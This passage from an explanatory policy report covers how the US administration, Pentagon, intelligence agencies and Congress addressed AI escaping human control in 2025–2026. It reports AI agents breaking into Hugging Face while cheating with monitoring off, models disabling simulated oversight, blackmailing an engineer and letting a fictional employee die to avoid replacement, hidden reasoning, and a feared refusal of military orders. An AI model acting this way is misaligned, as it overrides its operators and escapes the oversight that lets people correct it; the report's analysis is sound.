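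The group's charter asks it to prepare the government for "SI-enabled threats to our society" without allowing excessive rules or "regulatory capture", which Sacks had accused Anthropic of a year earlier. "SI-enabled threats" could include an agent that acts on its own, but the phrase more naturally means threats from people whom AI has helped. The choice of an intelligence chief, Clayton, to lead the group suggests that Trump regards AI as a security matter. Clayton has already rejected the main proposal from those who fear losing control of AI, which is that companies should slow down to allow proper evaluation of new models. Amodei had argued for this in September, with support from Altman and Elon Musk. "I don't think any American should think that that's a good strategy," Clayton told CNBC.

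### The Justice Department's task force

Todd Blanche, the attorney general, set up a task force of his own in a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. He described the danger as misuse by foreign states and their proxies, international criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud. *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), by the law firm Bracewell, lists the task force's six functions, which include coordinating investigations, recommending priorities and acting as the department's main contact with Clayton's Force. MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force* quotes Blanche's promise that "bad actors at home or abroad" would not manipulate the technology.

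The new body also absorbed one that Blanche's predecessor, Pam Bondi, had created in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws in court. The same officials therefore pursue people who misuse AI and oversee lawsuits against states that the administration thinks regulate it too much.

Stephen Weiss, one of the task force's two leaders, also wants to press companies to maintain safeguards over how their systems behave, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The Department of Justice (2026) made this more concrete on 3 December by publishing guidance on how prosecutors should judge companies' compliance programmes, the internal rules and checks meant to prevent lawbreaking. Prosecutors may treat a company with a good programme more leniently if something goes wrong. Announcing the guidance, Weiss urged companies to "scope agent authority, monitor impact in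 real time, and welcome independent testing".

These measures would address most of what went wrong at OpenAI in July, when agents exceeded their task while the monitoring system was off. But the department justified them as protection against crime, and prosecutors can use them only when there is a crime to prosecute. The main federal law against hacking punishes people who enter computers knowingly or intentionally. If an agent breaks in on its own initiative, a prosecutor must still find a person who had the required state of mind.

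The dangers named in the administration's own acts follow a fairly steady pattern.

| Act | Foreign states or nationals | Criminals and other users | AI acting on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's new tasks, June 2025 | Back doors in foreign models | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons | Not named |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Theft of technology, adversaries' models | Cyberattacks and weapons | Unpredictable behaviour, as an obstacle to military use |
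| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Theft of technology | Illegal access to computers | Not named |
| Export controls, June 2026 | Foreign users' access | A jailbreak | Not named |
| Justice task force, October 2026 | Foreign states and their proxies | Organised crime and fraud | Not named |
| Compliance guidance, December 2026 | Threats to national interests | New kinds of crime | Limits on agents' authority, as a safeguard |

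### The administration's case

Trump's officials start from the claim that falling behind is the greatest danger. Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", and the reason Vance gave Douthat is that whoever builds the most powerful AI will set the terms for everyone else. Trump's June order says that cutting bureaucracy has brought growth and investment, and that working closely with industry will quickly put the best and most secure technology to use against any threat. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents innovation, cybersecurity and American leadership as parts of a single policy.

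The strongest part of this case is about defence. If models are about to become excellent hackers, hospitals and banks need to find and repair their weaknesses before attackers do, and they will need the same models to do it. The June order gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities a way to get that help. Repairing a flaw protects against both criminals and runaway agents, so officials can reduce the harm from loss of control without settling whether it is likely.

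Administration officials also prefer enforcing existing laws to creating a regulator. A licensing agency burdens every company in advance, including those that a prosecutor would have no reason to pursue. Stanley Woodward, the associate attorney general, presented the December guidance as a way to give companies "predictability". The administration has also not ruled out cooperating with its rival, China. In September it agreed with Beijing on a channel for AI incidents.

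### The critics' case

Some critics share most of the administration's aims but object to its methods. On 9 September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) thanked the administration for its efforts on safe innovation and asked Trump to publish the voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which the government had kept confidential. Like the five senators, the signatories wanted rules that outsiders could read. Secrecy can be justified for the NSA's tests, because a published list of hacking tasks would help companies train for them and attackers learn from them, but it is harder to justify for the review procedure.

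A commentary in Mint called Clayton's remit "a fine starting place" but described Washington as "concerningly disengaged" until recently. It listed "perhaps even civilization" among the things at stake.

People who fear loss of control have a more basic objection, which is that the race argument assumes the winner will control what it has built. If nobody can control it, an American victory is no protection, and the accident would most likely happen at an American company, since American companies lead. The administration has not publicly answered this point. It could reply that a company under pressure to sell reliable products will solve the problem of control along the way, which is roughly what the Action Plan's passage on military use implies. The July breach counts against that reply, because OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to contain its agents and still failed.

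Few of the critics have explained what the United States should do if China refuses to slow down, which weakens their position. Vance at least admitted he was uncertain about that. But most of the measures at issue in 2026, such as compulsory incident reports or independent checks on internal testing, would cause far less delay than a pause, so his argument does little to rule them out.

### What the Force had produced by December

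Clayton said in October that the Force would report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the beginning of February 2027. The results visible by early December came from other agencies. Besides the Justice Department's guidance, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the national cyber director issued a joint statement on 2 December about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps communications and payments secret. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that AI companies had told the agencies of discoveries that weaken some methods now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat but wanted faster upgrades because they expected criminals and adversaries to obtain the same abilities.

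The Force's report will also cover how the government handles disclosures of security breaches, the subject on which Hugging Face and OpenAI had given it the most material. Its recommendations will address how agencies can respond better with their existing powers. Unless that changes, Clayton will not ask Congress for authority to inspect a model before its developer starts testing it.

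## What have defence and intelligence bodies said about AI that escapes control?

The Pentagon had a written policy on machines that act without an operator more than ten years before Altman testified to the Senate. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, signed Directive 3000.09 on 21 November 2012. The directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), repeatedly mentions "loss of control", but the full wording is "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". Carter's officials were worried that an enemy might take over an American weapon, for instance by hacking it. Some passages have only "loss of control of the system", which sounds more like the warning that Bengio and Russell later gave the Senate. But this is probably an abbreviation, because the section on testing refers back to the paragraph with the full wording.

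Defence specialists continued to use "loss of control" to describe a problem with weapons. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, proposed seven principles for autonomous weapons that would preserve human judgement and reduce the chance of "loss of control of the system". An official who had learned the phrase this way could reasonably conclude, on hearing an AI researcher use it, that the Pentagon had dealt with the subject years ago.

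### The directive on autonomous weapons

Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, approved the Department of Defense's revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), on 25 January 2023. It drops the phrase "loss of control" and refers instead to unauthorised parties "interfering with the operation of the system". Its main concern is still unintended engagements, meaning the use of force against people or things that commanders or operators did not mean to target.

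The directive defines a failure as a loss of intended functionality, or an inability to perform as intended or designed. That definition is broad enough to include misalignment, but its example causes are human error, coding mistakes, jamming, decoys, enemy cyberattacks and unexpected situations on the battlefield. They do not include a system that works well but pursues an aim its designers did not give it.

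The Pentagon's rules for that danger are demanding. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops use it. The officials must verify that trained operators can switch off its functions and that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. If the weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or ask an operator. Some defensive systems are exempt, such as supervised weapons that intercept incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Even so, the Pentagon has long had rules for what happens before a dangerous system enters service, and Liam Byrne's committee found that Britain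 lacked such rules for AI companies in 2026.

The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or any system that is not a weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that it also does not bind the CIA, which has been actively involved in using armed drones. The directive would not have applied to the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 even if the Pentagon had been testing them.

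### Why the military prefers to talk about weapons

The directive requires designers to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the 2023 revision, emphasised human judgement when he presented the revision to reporters. He described a new working group to support the senior reviewers as "part of what we view as good governance" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

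The directive does not require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted before the 2023 revision that the phrase had never appeared in Pentagon policy, and the revised text does not use it either. Yet NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes an unnamed defence official as saying that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop". The statement is defensible if it means only that a person decides to activate the weapon, but otherwise it contradicts the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon. The public can therefore get a misleading account of policy even on the control question that the Pentagon knows best.

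Soldiers have good reasons to think about control of AI in terms of weapons. A weapon has an operator, a target and a commander who must answer for its use under the law of war, and engineers can test it on a range. Soldiers also know the consequences of hitting the wrong target. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) draws on his Ranger platoon's 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009 to argue for keeping human judgement in decisions to fire. The preference extends beyond the United States. The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, compared what the United States, Britain, NATO and Israel had published on AI targeting, and found that Australia's partners used three different policy formulations.

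However, this way of thinking about control assumes that someone is operating the machine and that it will respond to them. That assumption is disputed for advanced general-purpose AI, since models in some experiments have disabled simulated oversight. An agent that copies itself to another computer or falsifies a record also uses no force, so human judgement over the use of force doesn't apply. And the Pentagon's review begins when it develops a weapon, whereas a general-purpose model usually reaches the military after a company has trained it.

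The Pentagon's own AI projects do not always follow its principles for responsible AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials behind 10 of more than 300 projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that four reported requirements that did not align with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The sample is small, and some projects were at an early stage. But the office that helps to teach the principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, and the GAO thought the Pentagon unlikely to fill the rest.

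### The October 2024 memorandum

On 24 October 2024 President Biden signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which dealt with general-purpose models. The memorandum warned that harm could occur "even without malicious intent" if AI systems lacked sufficient protections, and told several agencies to test frontier models.

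| Agency | Type of test | What the tests covered |
|---|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute | Voluntary, unclassified | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, "system autonomy" |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Classified | How far a misused model could speed up cyberattacks |
| Energy Department | Classified and unclassified | Nuclear and radiological risks |
| Energy and Homeland Security departments, with the institute | Classified, after a planning stage | Deliberate chemical and biological threats |

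The institute had 180 days to seek early tests of at least two frontier models. It was to assess whether they could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" and automate the development of other models with dangerous abilities. Both abilities matter for loss of control. The wording doesn't specify whether a model would be acting on a criminal's instructions or on its own initiative, but testing what it can do unaided is useful in either case.

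The intelligence agencies had narrower tasks. The NSA, which knows most about breaking into computers, was to consider what people could do with a model, while a civilian institute that depended on companies' cooperation looked at autonomy. Officials listed weapons, cyberattacks, harassment and malicious use as topics on which the institute should advise developers, but did not list autonomy. The memorandum is therefore evidence that Biden's security staff took the possibility of AI escaping control seriously enough to test for it, though they were much more concerned about misuse.

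### Who can switch the system off?

Trump left this memorandum in force for more than sixteen months after revoking Biden's executive order. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced it on 5 June 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the change as a shift from prioritizing cautious governance to prioritizing fast adoption.

The new memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary, and steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives. A safety researcher could accept both definitions. Trump also told agencies to prioritise research on both qualities, if Congress funds it. But the memorandum's definition of responding to AI incidents gives technical malfunctions and hostile attacks as examples, not a system that resists its operators.

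Trump's most specific instruction about control is that agencies must ensure that no commercial firm or adversary can disable an AI system on which American forces depend, or change it significantly without the government's knowledge and approval. The Pentagon had just fought with Anthropic over this issue. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Pentagon then took unprecedented coercive action against Anthropic, which had refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

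The military has a strong case, because a commander cannot depend on a tool that a company may withdraw during a war. But the instruction has a drawback if a model itself misbehaves. OpenAI ended the July breach by stopping its own tests and isolating the model. If a supplier could not do that to a military system, the government would need its own way to detect the fault and shut the system down.

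The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to rewrite Directive 3000.09. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Hegseth how he would protect American and allied troops if the new version brought weapons into service faster, compressed testing or limited commanders' judgement (Gallego, 2026, in a letter obtained by DefenseScoop, 2026). His questions were about malfunctioning weapons. In late July, while the update was still pending, Just Security published an article calling for tighter definitions and noting that some weapons that can operate fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy.

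Outside weapons policy, the Pentagon has adopted at least one rule that could help guard against an untrustworthy AI. Guidance that took effect on 8 September treats AI-written code as "unverified input", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Developers must review and test the code before using it, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect security or safety. Officials wrote the rule with bugs and security holes in mind, but careful review could also catch sabotage by a misaligned model. Review would not stop an agent from doing harm while it worked.

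### The annual threat assessment

The US intelligence agencies give Congress a public assessment of threats each year. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, presented the 2026 edition to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 18 March, accompanied by the heads of the CIA, the FBI, the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. In *Opening Statement As Delivered* (2026), Gabbard said she was conveying the agencies' assessment, and ODNI's *2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) describes itself as the work of the entire intelligence community.

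*US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (Defense One, 2026) highlights AI's use in combat and its importance to economic competition. *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment* (Wang, 2026) lists AI with quantum computing among the assessment's technological challenges. *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* (Kozlowskyj, 2026) describes a contest for national power in which China is the leading competitor. In these accounts, the danger is what other countries will do with AI.

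An assessment of this kind is unlikely to warn about loss of control, whatever its writers think. It covers the coming year, and a month earlier Bengio and colleagues had found no immediate risk. Intelligence agencies also focus mainly on foreign threats. Trump's June memorandum told the director of national intelligence to collect more intelligence on foreign AI that threatens the United States, but the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face four months after Gabbard's hearing belonged to a company in San Francisco.

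### The Pentagon's AGI committee

Congress has asked the military to plan further ahead for AI. In July 2025 the Senate bill *119 S2604 IS* (2025) proposed an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. That December, DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported that negotiators from both chambers had added a similar body to the annual defence bill under a milder name, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The defence bill became law on 18 December.

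The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) gave the Pentagon until 1 April 2026 to set the committee up. The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, and its members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services. They must meet at least every three months. Their main tasks are:

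- to write policy for AI more advanced than any now in existence, including systems that approach or achieve AGI;
- to forecast which technologies could lead to AGI;
- to assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI, and how to defend against their use of it;
- to study how advanced AI would affect commanders, including whether people could override it.

The last task comes closest to addressing loss of control. Congress wanted guardrails that keep "appropriate human decision making", though only "to the extent practical", and an assessment of the technical and other ways people could override an AI system. The committee could examine whether an override would work on a system that tried to evade it, but the law doesn't require it to. The law also doesn't define AGI, as Lawfare observed, so officers could plan for a better targeting assistant or for a machine that outperforms its commanders.

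Other parts of the same law deal with present systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes a team that will set Pentagon-wide standards for testing AI models, and a task force on sandboxes for experiments. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) requires the team to assess major AI systems by 2028. Another provision directs the NSA to develop guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states, which again treats the threat as coming from outside the model.

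The deputy secretary must send the steering committee's findings to the congressional defence committees by 31 January 2027. The law also requires the deputy secretary to publish the unclassified part, but sets no date for publication and allows a classified annex. Biden's 2024 memorandum also had a classified annex, and the only subject it named for the annex was countering adversaries' use of AI. Trump ordered that another be produced within 90 days of his own memorandum. Outsiders cannot tell whether any of the classified text deals with a system acting on its own, so the government may have plans for this that do not appear in the published documents.

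### Serving officials on either side

In November 2026 the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to Burnham about AI outpacing human control. Their letter is plainer than any of these American documents. The institute is not an intelligence agency, but its staff test frontier models themselves.

Jay Clayton, Gabbard's successor, was giving a view on policy when he rejected a slowdown, while the British directors were describing what may happen. An intelligence chief could fully accept their forecast and still reject a slowdown if he thought an uncontrolled Chinese system more dangerous than an uncontrolled American one.

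## How did Congress's view change in 2025 and 2026?

In the spring of 2025, most members of Congress who spoke about advanced AI were worried that China would build it first. On 8 May Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Sam Altman and other executives urged a hands-off approach, and the discussion was about chips, electricity and how to stay ahead of Beijing. The blogger thezvi, who follows AI policy closely, later called the hearing "highly painful" in *Congress Asks Better Questions*.

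Seven weeks later, on 25 June, the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party met to discuss why American AI had to lead. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, opened by describing a new Cold War with AI at its centre. The official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2025), shows that most members shared his view and that a few also worried about AI itself.

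### The China committee, June 2025

Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the senior Democrat, played a clip that he said was from the film *The Matrix*. He said it showed the last of humankind fighting "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control". He then warned that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI, which would seek to "surveil and suppress us". He did not distinguish the danger of an army that nobody controls from the opposite danger of a surveillance system that Beijing controls, but his remedy covered both. He said that AI, whether American or Chinese, "should not be released until we know it is safe", and he was working on a bill to require that AGI be aligned with human values and obey the laws that apply to people.

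Mark Beall did the most to separate the two dangers. He had helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and now ran government affairs for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. He told the committee that the United States was in two races, the familiar one with China for commercial, military and political advantage and another towards superintelligence. He called the second race "humanity against time" because people might lose control of such systems. He thought a crisis could follow if any country built superintelligence, particularly a hostile one.

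Beall wanted America to win the first race through tighter controls on chips and much faster adoption of AI by the military and intelligence agencies. For the second, he asked Congress to set up a classified programme to measure the risk of losing control. If uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, he also wanted narrow talks with China about limits that both sides could verify. This approach let members of Congress who were hawkish on China take the warning seriously without giving up the competition. Beall did not explain how a country could pursue the first race at full speed without also speeding up the second, since both involve the same companies and chips.

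Fourteen members asked questions, four of them about AI acting against the people who made or ran it. Krishnamoorthi asked Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, about an experiment in which a model had let a fictional employee die to avoid being replaced. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, raised a test in which Anthropic's Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer. Clark told him not to worry, because American companies looked for such behaviour and published what they found. Dunn then asked about models that behave well for months before they change. Clark said a team would need about a month to check one model for that, and Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

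Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, said AI might soon do its own research and solve problems "in ways sometimes that we can't control". He asked what red line the Chinese must not cross. Beall said it was the point where an AGI-level system could build its own successors. That answer was not specific to China, and an American company would probably reach the line first. Moran agreed that the line was critical and concluded that the United States had to win the race.

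Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, made the hearing's best-known remark when he said that the testimony "has scared the hell out of many of these committee members". He seems to have been afraid mainly of losing, because he went on to say "We have got to win" and asked where companies should put their data centres and whether too much attention to safety would slow America down. Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist on the panel, said it absolutely could. Clark disagreed, pointing out that seat belts and airbags had helped manufacturers sell more cars.

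Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, came closest to the warning researchers had been giving. She asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own advanced systems, with consequences for everyone. She also asked whether "a loss of control by any nation-state, including our own" could produce "an independent AGI or ASI actor" (ASI is artificial superintelligence) that the whole world would have to deal with. Tokuda had spent most of her five minutes on agency budgets and the electricity grid, so she ran out of time before anyone on the panel could answer aloud and asked for written answers.

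Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* described an awareness among the members that "would have been unthinkable just months ago". The blogger thezvi welcomed the good questions but considered most of the hearing rhetoric about democracy beating authoritarianism. Both descriptions fit the transcript. In the same week, Transformer noted that Congress seemed ready to bar states from regulating AI for a decade, which is hard to reconcile with alarm. The Senate removed that provision a few days later, 99 to 1, although many senators were defending their states' authority, not responding to the risk of AI escaping human control.

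### A machine that refuses an order

Ten months later, members voiced a much wider mix of fears. In April 2026 a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on AI and American power, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Several members worried about Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had just restricted because it was so good at hacking. Others raised chatbots and sensitive government data, faked pornography and data centres' energy use. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, compared one company's automated factories to *Star Trek* and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

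John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that an AI system might stop American forces from taking lethal action because it had decided the action was immoral, the opposite of what most warnings describe. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over safeguards the company refused to remove may well have prompted this concern. A system that overrules its operator on moral grounds is a real control problem, since it puts its own judgement above a person's. But a model that refuses and then does nothing is the easiest kind to deal with, because the commander can switch to another tool. Training a military model never to refuse would also remove one of the few things that might stop it from carrying out an unlawful order.

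Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the panel whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction" by competing in the AI race. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us," though he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would adopt sensible guardrails.

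Divisions within Frost's own party were part of the difficulty. In June, before any of the summer's incidents came to light, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that some Democrats favored compromise with Republicans while others wanted sweeping rules of their own. A leading House Democrat had already undercut a bipartisan draft.

### From the breach to the Coxon resignation

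After OpenAI admitted in July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, several members wrote to the company for details. The first bill, a bipartisan kill-switch proposal of 23 July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down. Ted Lieu, one of the sponsors, told CNN that people had to be able to turn off agents that went rogue. Otherwise, he said, everyone might as well move to an island in the South Pacific "and wait for the apocalypse" (*Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act*, eNCA, 2026, from Agence France-Presse).

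On 3 September Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House, went much further. According to the announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, their bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". Sanders presented the pause as a way of holding companies to their word, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all said at some point that they would stop if their systems outpaced their safeguards. The announcement also quoted a few of the agents' stranger messages, such as "We should obey collective", but a few frightening lines picked from so large a record reveal little about what the agents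 were doing.

Sanders's earlier concern about AI was jobs. A report from his office warned in October 2025 that AI could wipe out nearly 100 million American jobs, and in the summer of 2026 he proposed paying Americans $1,000 a year from a public stake in AI companies (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). In September he was still criticizing the "oligarchs" of big technology companies, but now for building machines that humans could not control.

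Five days after that announcement, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and the AI industry. He had worked for OpenAI and then Anthropic over three years, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving systems. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, publicly said Coxon was right. Rozen reported for Reuters on 10 September that the reaction from lawmakers was broader than it had been to earlier warnings from company staff, and included some who rarely spoke forcefully about AI.

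Coxon's message was much like the one William Saunders had given the Senate two years earlier, after which little happened. This time, members had spent the summer reading about AI agents that broke into real companies, and the midterm elections were eight weeks away. Patty Murray of Washington, the senior Democrat on the committee that allocates federal money, called for rules, as did Chris Murphy of Connecticut and Mark Kelly of Arizona, both possible presidential candidates. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session of Congress on AI. Cruz said on *The View* that he was writing a bill on "catastrophic risks" with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Work on that bill began before Coxon's message, as Thune had told Reuters in late July that he had been working on it "for quite a while".

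When the House returned on 14 September, it had four working days left before members went home to campaign. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some Democrats wanted the speaker, Mike Johnson, to delay the recess until the House had passed safeguards. Johnson had already told CNN that if Congress raced into an emergency session "we will lose the race to China". He preferred a meeting with the heads of AI companies, and he and Trump held one behind closed doors two weeks later.

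The Democratic leaders sounded more urgent. Chuck Schumer demanded a classified briefing for all senators on the testing of frontier models, China's access to chips and AI-enabled cyberattacks, and Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, said lawmakers had to "act urgently". *Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026) describes an AI program that one of Jeffries's staff had built to read colleagues' posts and draft lines for him. That same month, after Coxon resigned, the program produced a memo recommending "hearings/oversight" on AI "rather than a bill", and suggesting that Jeffries avoid echoing Coxon because Anthropic gave money to Democrats. Jeffries's office said that he did not know about the program and never used its material. The memo is therefore not evidence of what he believed, though it describes fairly well what Congress then did.

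The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reported that senators of both parties were due to spend an hour on 16 September with Geoffrey Hinton, Ajeya Cotra and Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for caution about AI. Sanders deliberately invited no companies, whereas technology executives had attended Schumer's forums in 2023 and discussed what rules they could accept. The organisers kept the session private, so it gives outsiders no better evidence of what senators understood than the forums did.

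### The "Rogue AI" hearing

The fullest public discussion took place on 30 September in a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee. Josh Hawley chaired the subcommittee, and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, was its senior minority member. Hawley had invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday and had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks.

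The witnesses addressed loss of control directly. Chris Painter, the president of METR, which had investigated the July breach, said OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in that test and that the attack on Hugging Face was "just an offshoot" of their more ambitious effort to cheat. Ruben Gallego, the Arizona Democrat, asked Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form that people could not clearly read. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn said. He explained that researchers had already found such reasoning in an OpenAI model the year before and had no reliable technical solution (Liu 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

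Daniel Kokotajlo, whose AI scenario JD Vance had read, explained why he expected the problem to get worse. Companies are trying to automate AI research, and he put the chance that they will succeed by the end of 2028 at about 50 per cent. The people in charge would then resemble a board of directors that depends on AI-written reports to learn what its all-AI company is doing. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, asked Congress to open the industry to much more outside scrutiny, since METR had been able to examine only one of several incidents. He also suggested that the government push companies to cut the share of their computing power used for AI research from roughly half to 10 per cent.

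No senator on the subcommittee disputed that agents had misbehaved, but they disagreed about what to do. Hawley planned a bill to make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and to make clear that the criminal penalties for hacking apply to both. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to consider strict liability where agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure, because prosecutors may struggle to prove intent. Under strict liability, a company pays for damage even if it was not careless.

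Liability does not require a regulator to understand the model in advance, and it gives companies a financial reason to keep their monitoring switched on, which OpenAI had not done. It suits ordinary accidents better than the danger Kokotajlo described, because nobody can collect compensation after an irreversible loss of control. It also depends on victims knowing they were harmed, and Kim worried that many incidents never become public.

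Disclosure therefore appealed to members of both parties. Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, asked about legislation on sharing information and reporting incidents. Kim said that voluntary promises would not be enough, a day after six companies had signed the White House accord. Richard Blumenthal wanted compulsory tests and promoted a bill he and Hawley had introduced a year earlier, which would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers that include loss of control. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes the exchange.

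The split over China crossed party lines. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, repeatedly said that the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, also worried about falling behind if China set no similar limits, and said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place". Gallego was skeptical and asked why a government that restricts the internet and social media so severely would let rogue agents loose in its own economy.

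Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity firm, told senators about an attacker who had used AI against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The AI directed the attacker to the network that runs the equipment and tried thousands of passwords, but it failed because the utility had changed its default ones. This was a familiar kind of danger, a person misusing AI, and Gaudette's advice about staff and information-sharing would have suited any hearing on hacking.

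### Who had changed?

Some of the members who raised the alarm in the autumn of 2026 had been doing so for years, so fewer members changed their minds after Coxon's resignation than the number of statements suggests. Blumenthal and Lieu had spoken up in 2023, and Murphy had published an essay about AI in June 2025 that Transformer took as a sign that Washington was waking up. Others had long been interested in AI but not in the danger that it could escape human control.

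| Member | Earlier record | After July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal (Democrat) | Asked about "safety brakes" and self-replicating AI, 2023 | Questioned OpenAI about its agents' evasions; wants compulsory tests |
| Lieu (Democrat) | Signed the extinction statement, 2023 | Sponsored the kill-switch bill |
| Moran (Republican) | Asked about AI that does its own research, June 2025 | Said Congress "cannot ignore the realities of AI" |
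| Hawley (Republican) | Corporate power and the right to sue, 2023; testing bill with Blumenthal, 2025 | Chaired the "Rogue AI" hearing; proposed liability for developers |
| Klobuchar (Democrat) | Election deepfakes and voice scams, 2023 | Working with Cruz and Thune on catastrophic risks |
| Cruz (Republican) | Chaired the hearing on winning the AI race, May 2025 | Writing the same bill |
| Sanders (independent) | Job losses, 2025 | Wants to ban superintelligence |

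Hawley had shifted his focus from corporate power to AI agents that broke into computers on their own, but his remedy had barely changed, since he already preferred lawsuits to a new agency. Klobuchar and Cruz are more likely to have changed their minds, because neither had emphasized this danger before. However, "catastrophic risk" covers a terrorist's virus as well as an AI that nobody can stop, and Cruz may have been persuaded mainly by the threat of a virus.

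Murray, Kelly and Luna's commitment is harder to judge. Members risk little by posting or appearing on television eight weeks before an election, and all three could drop the subject without anybody noticing.

### The new majority

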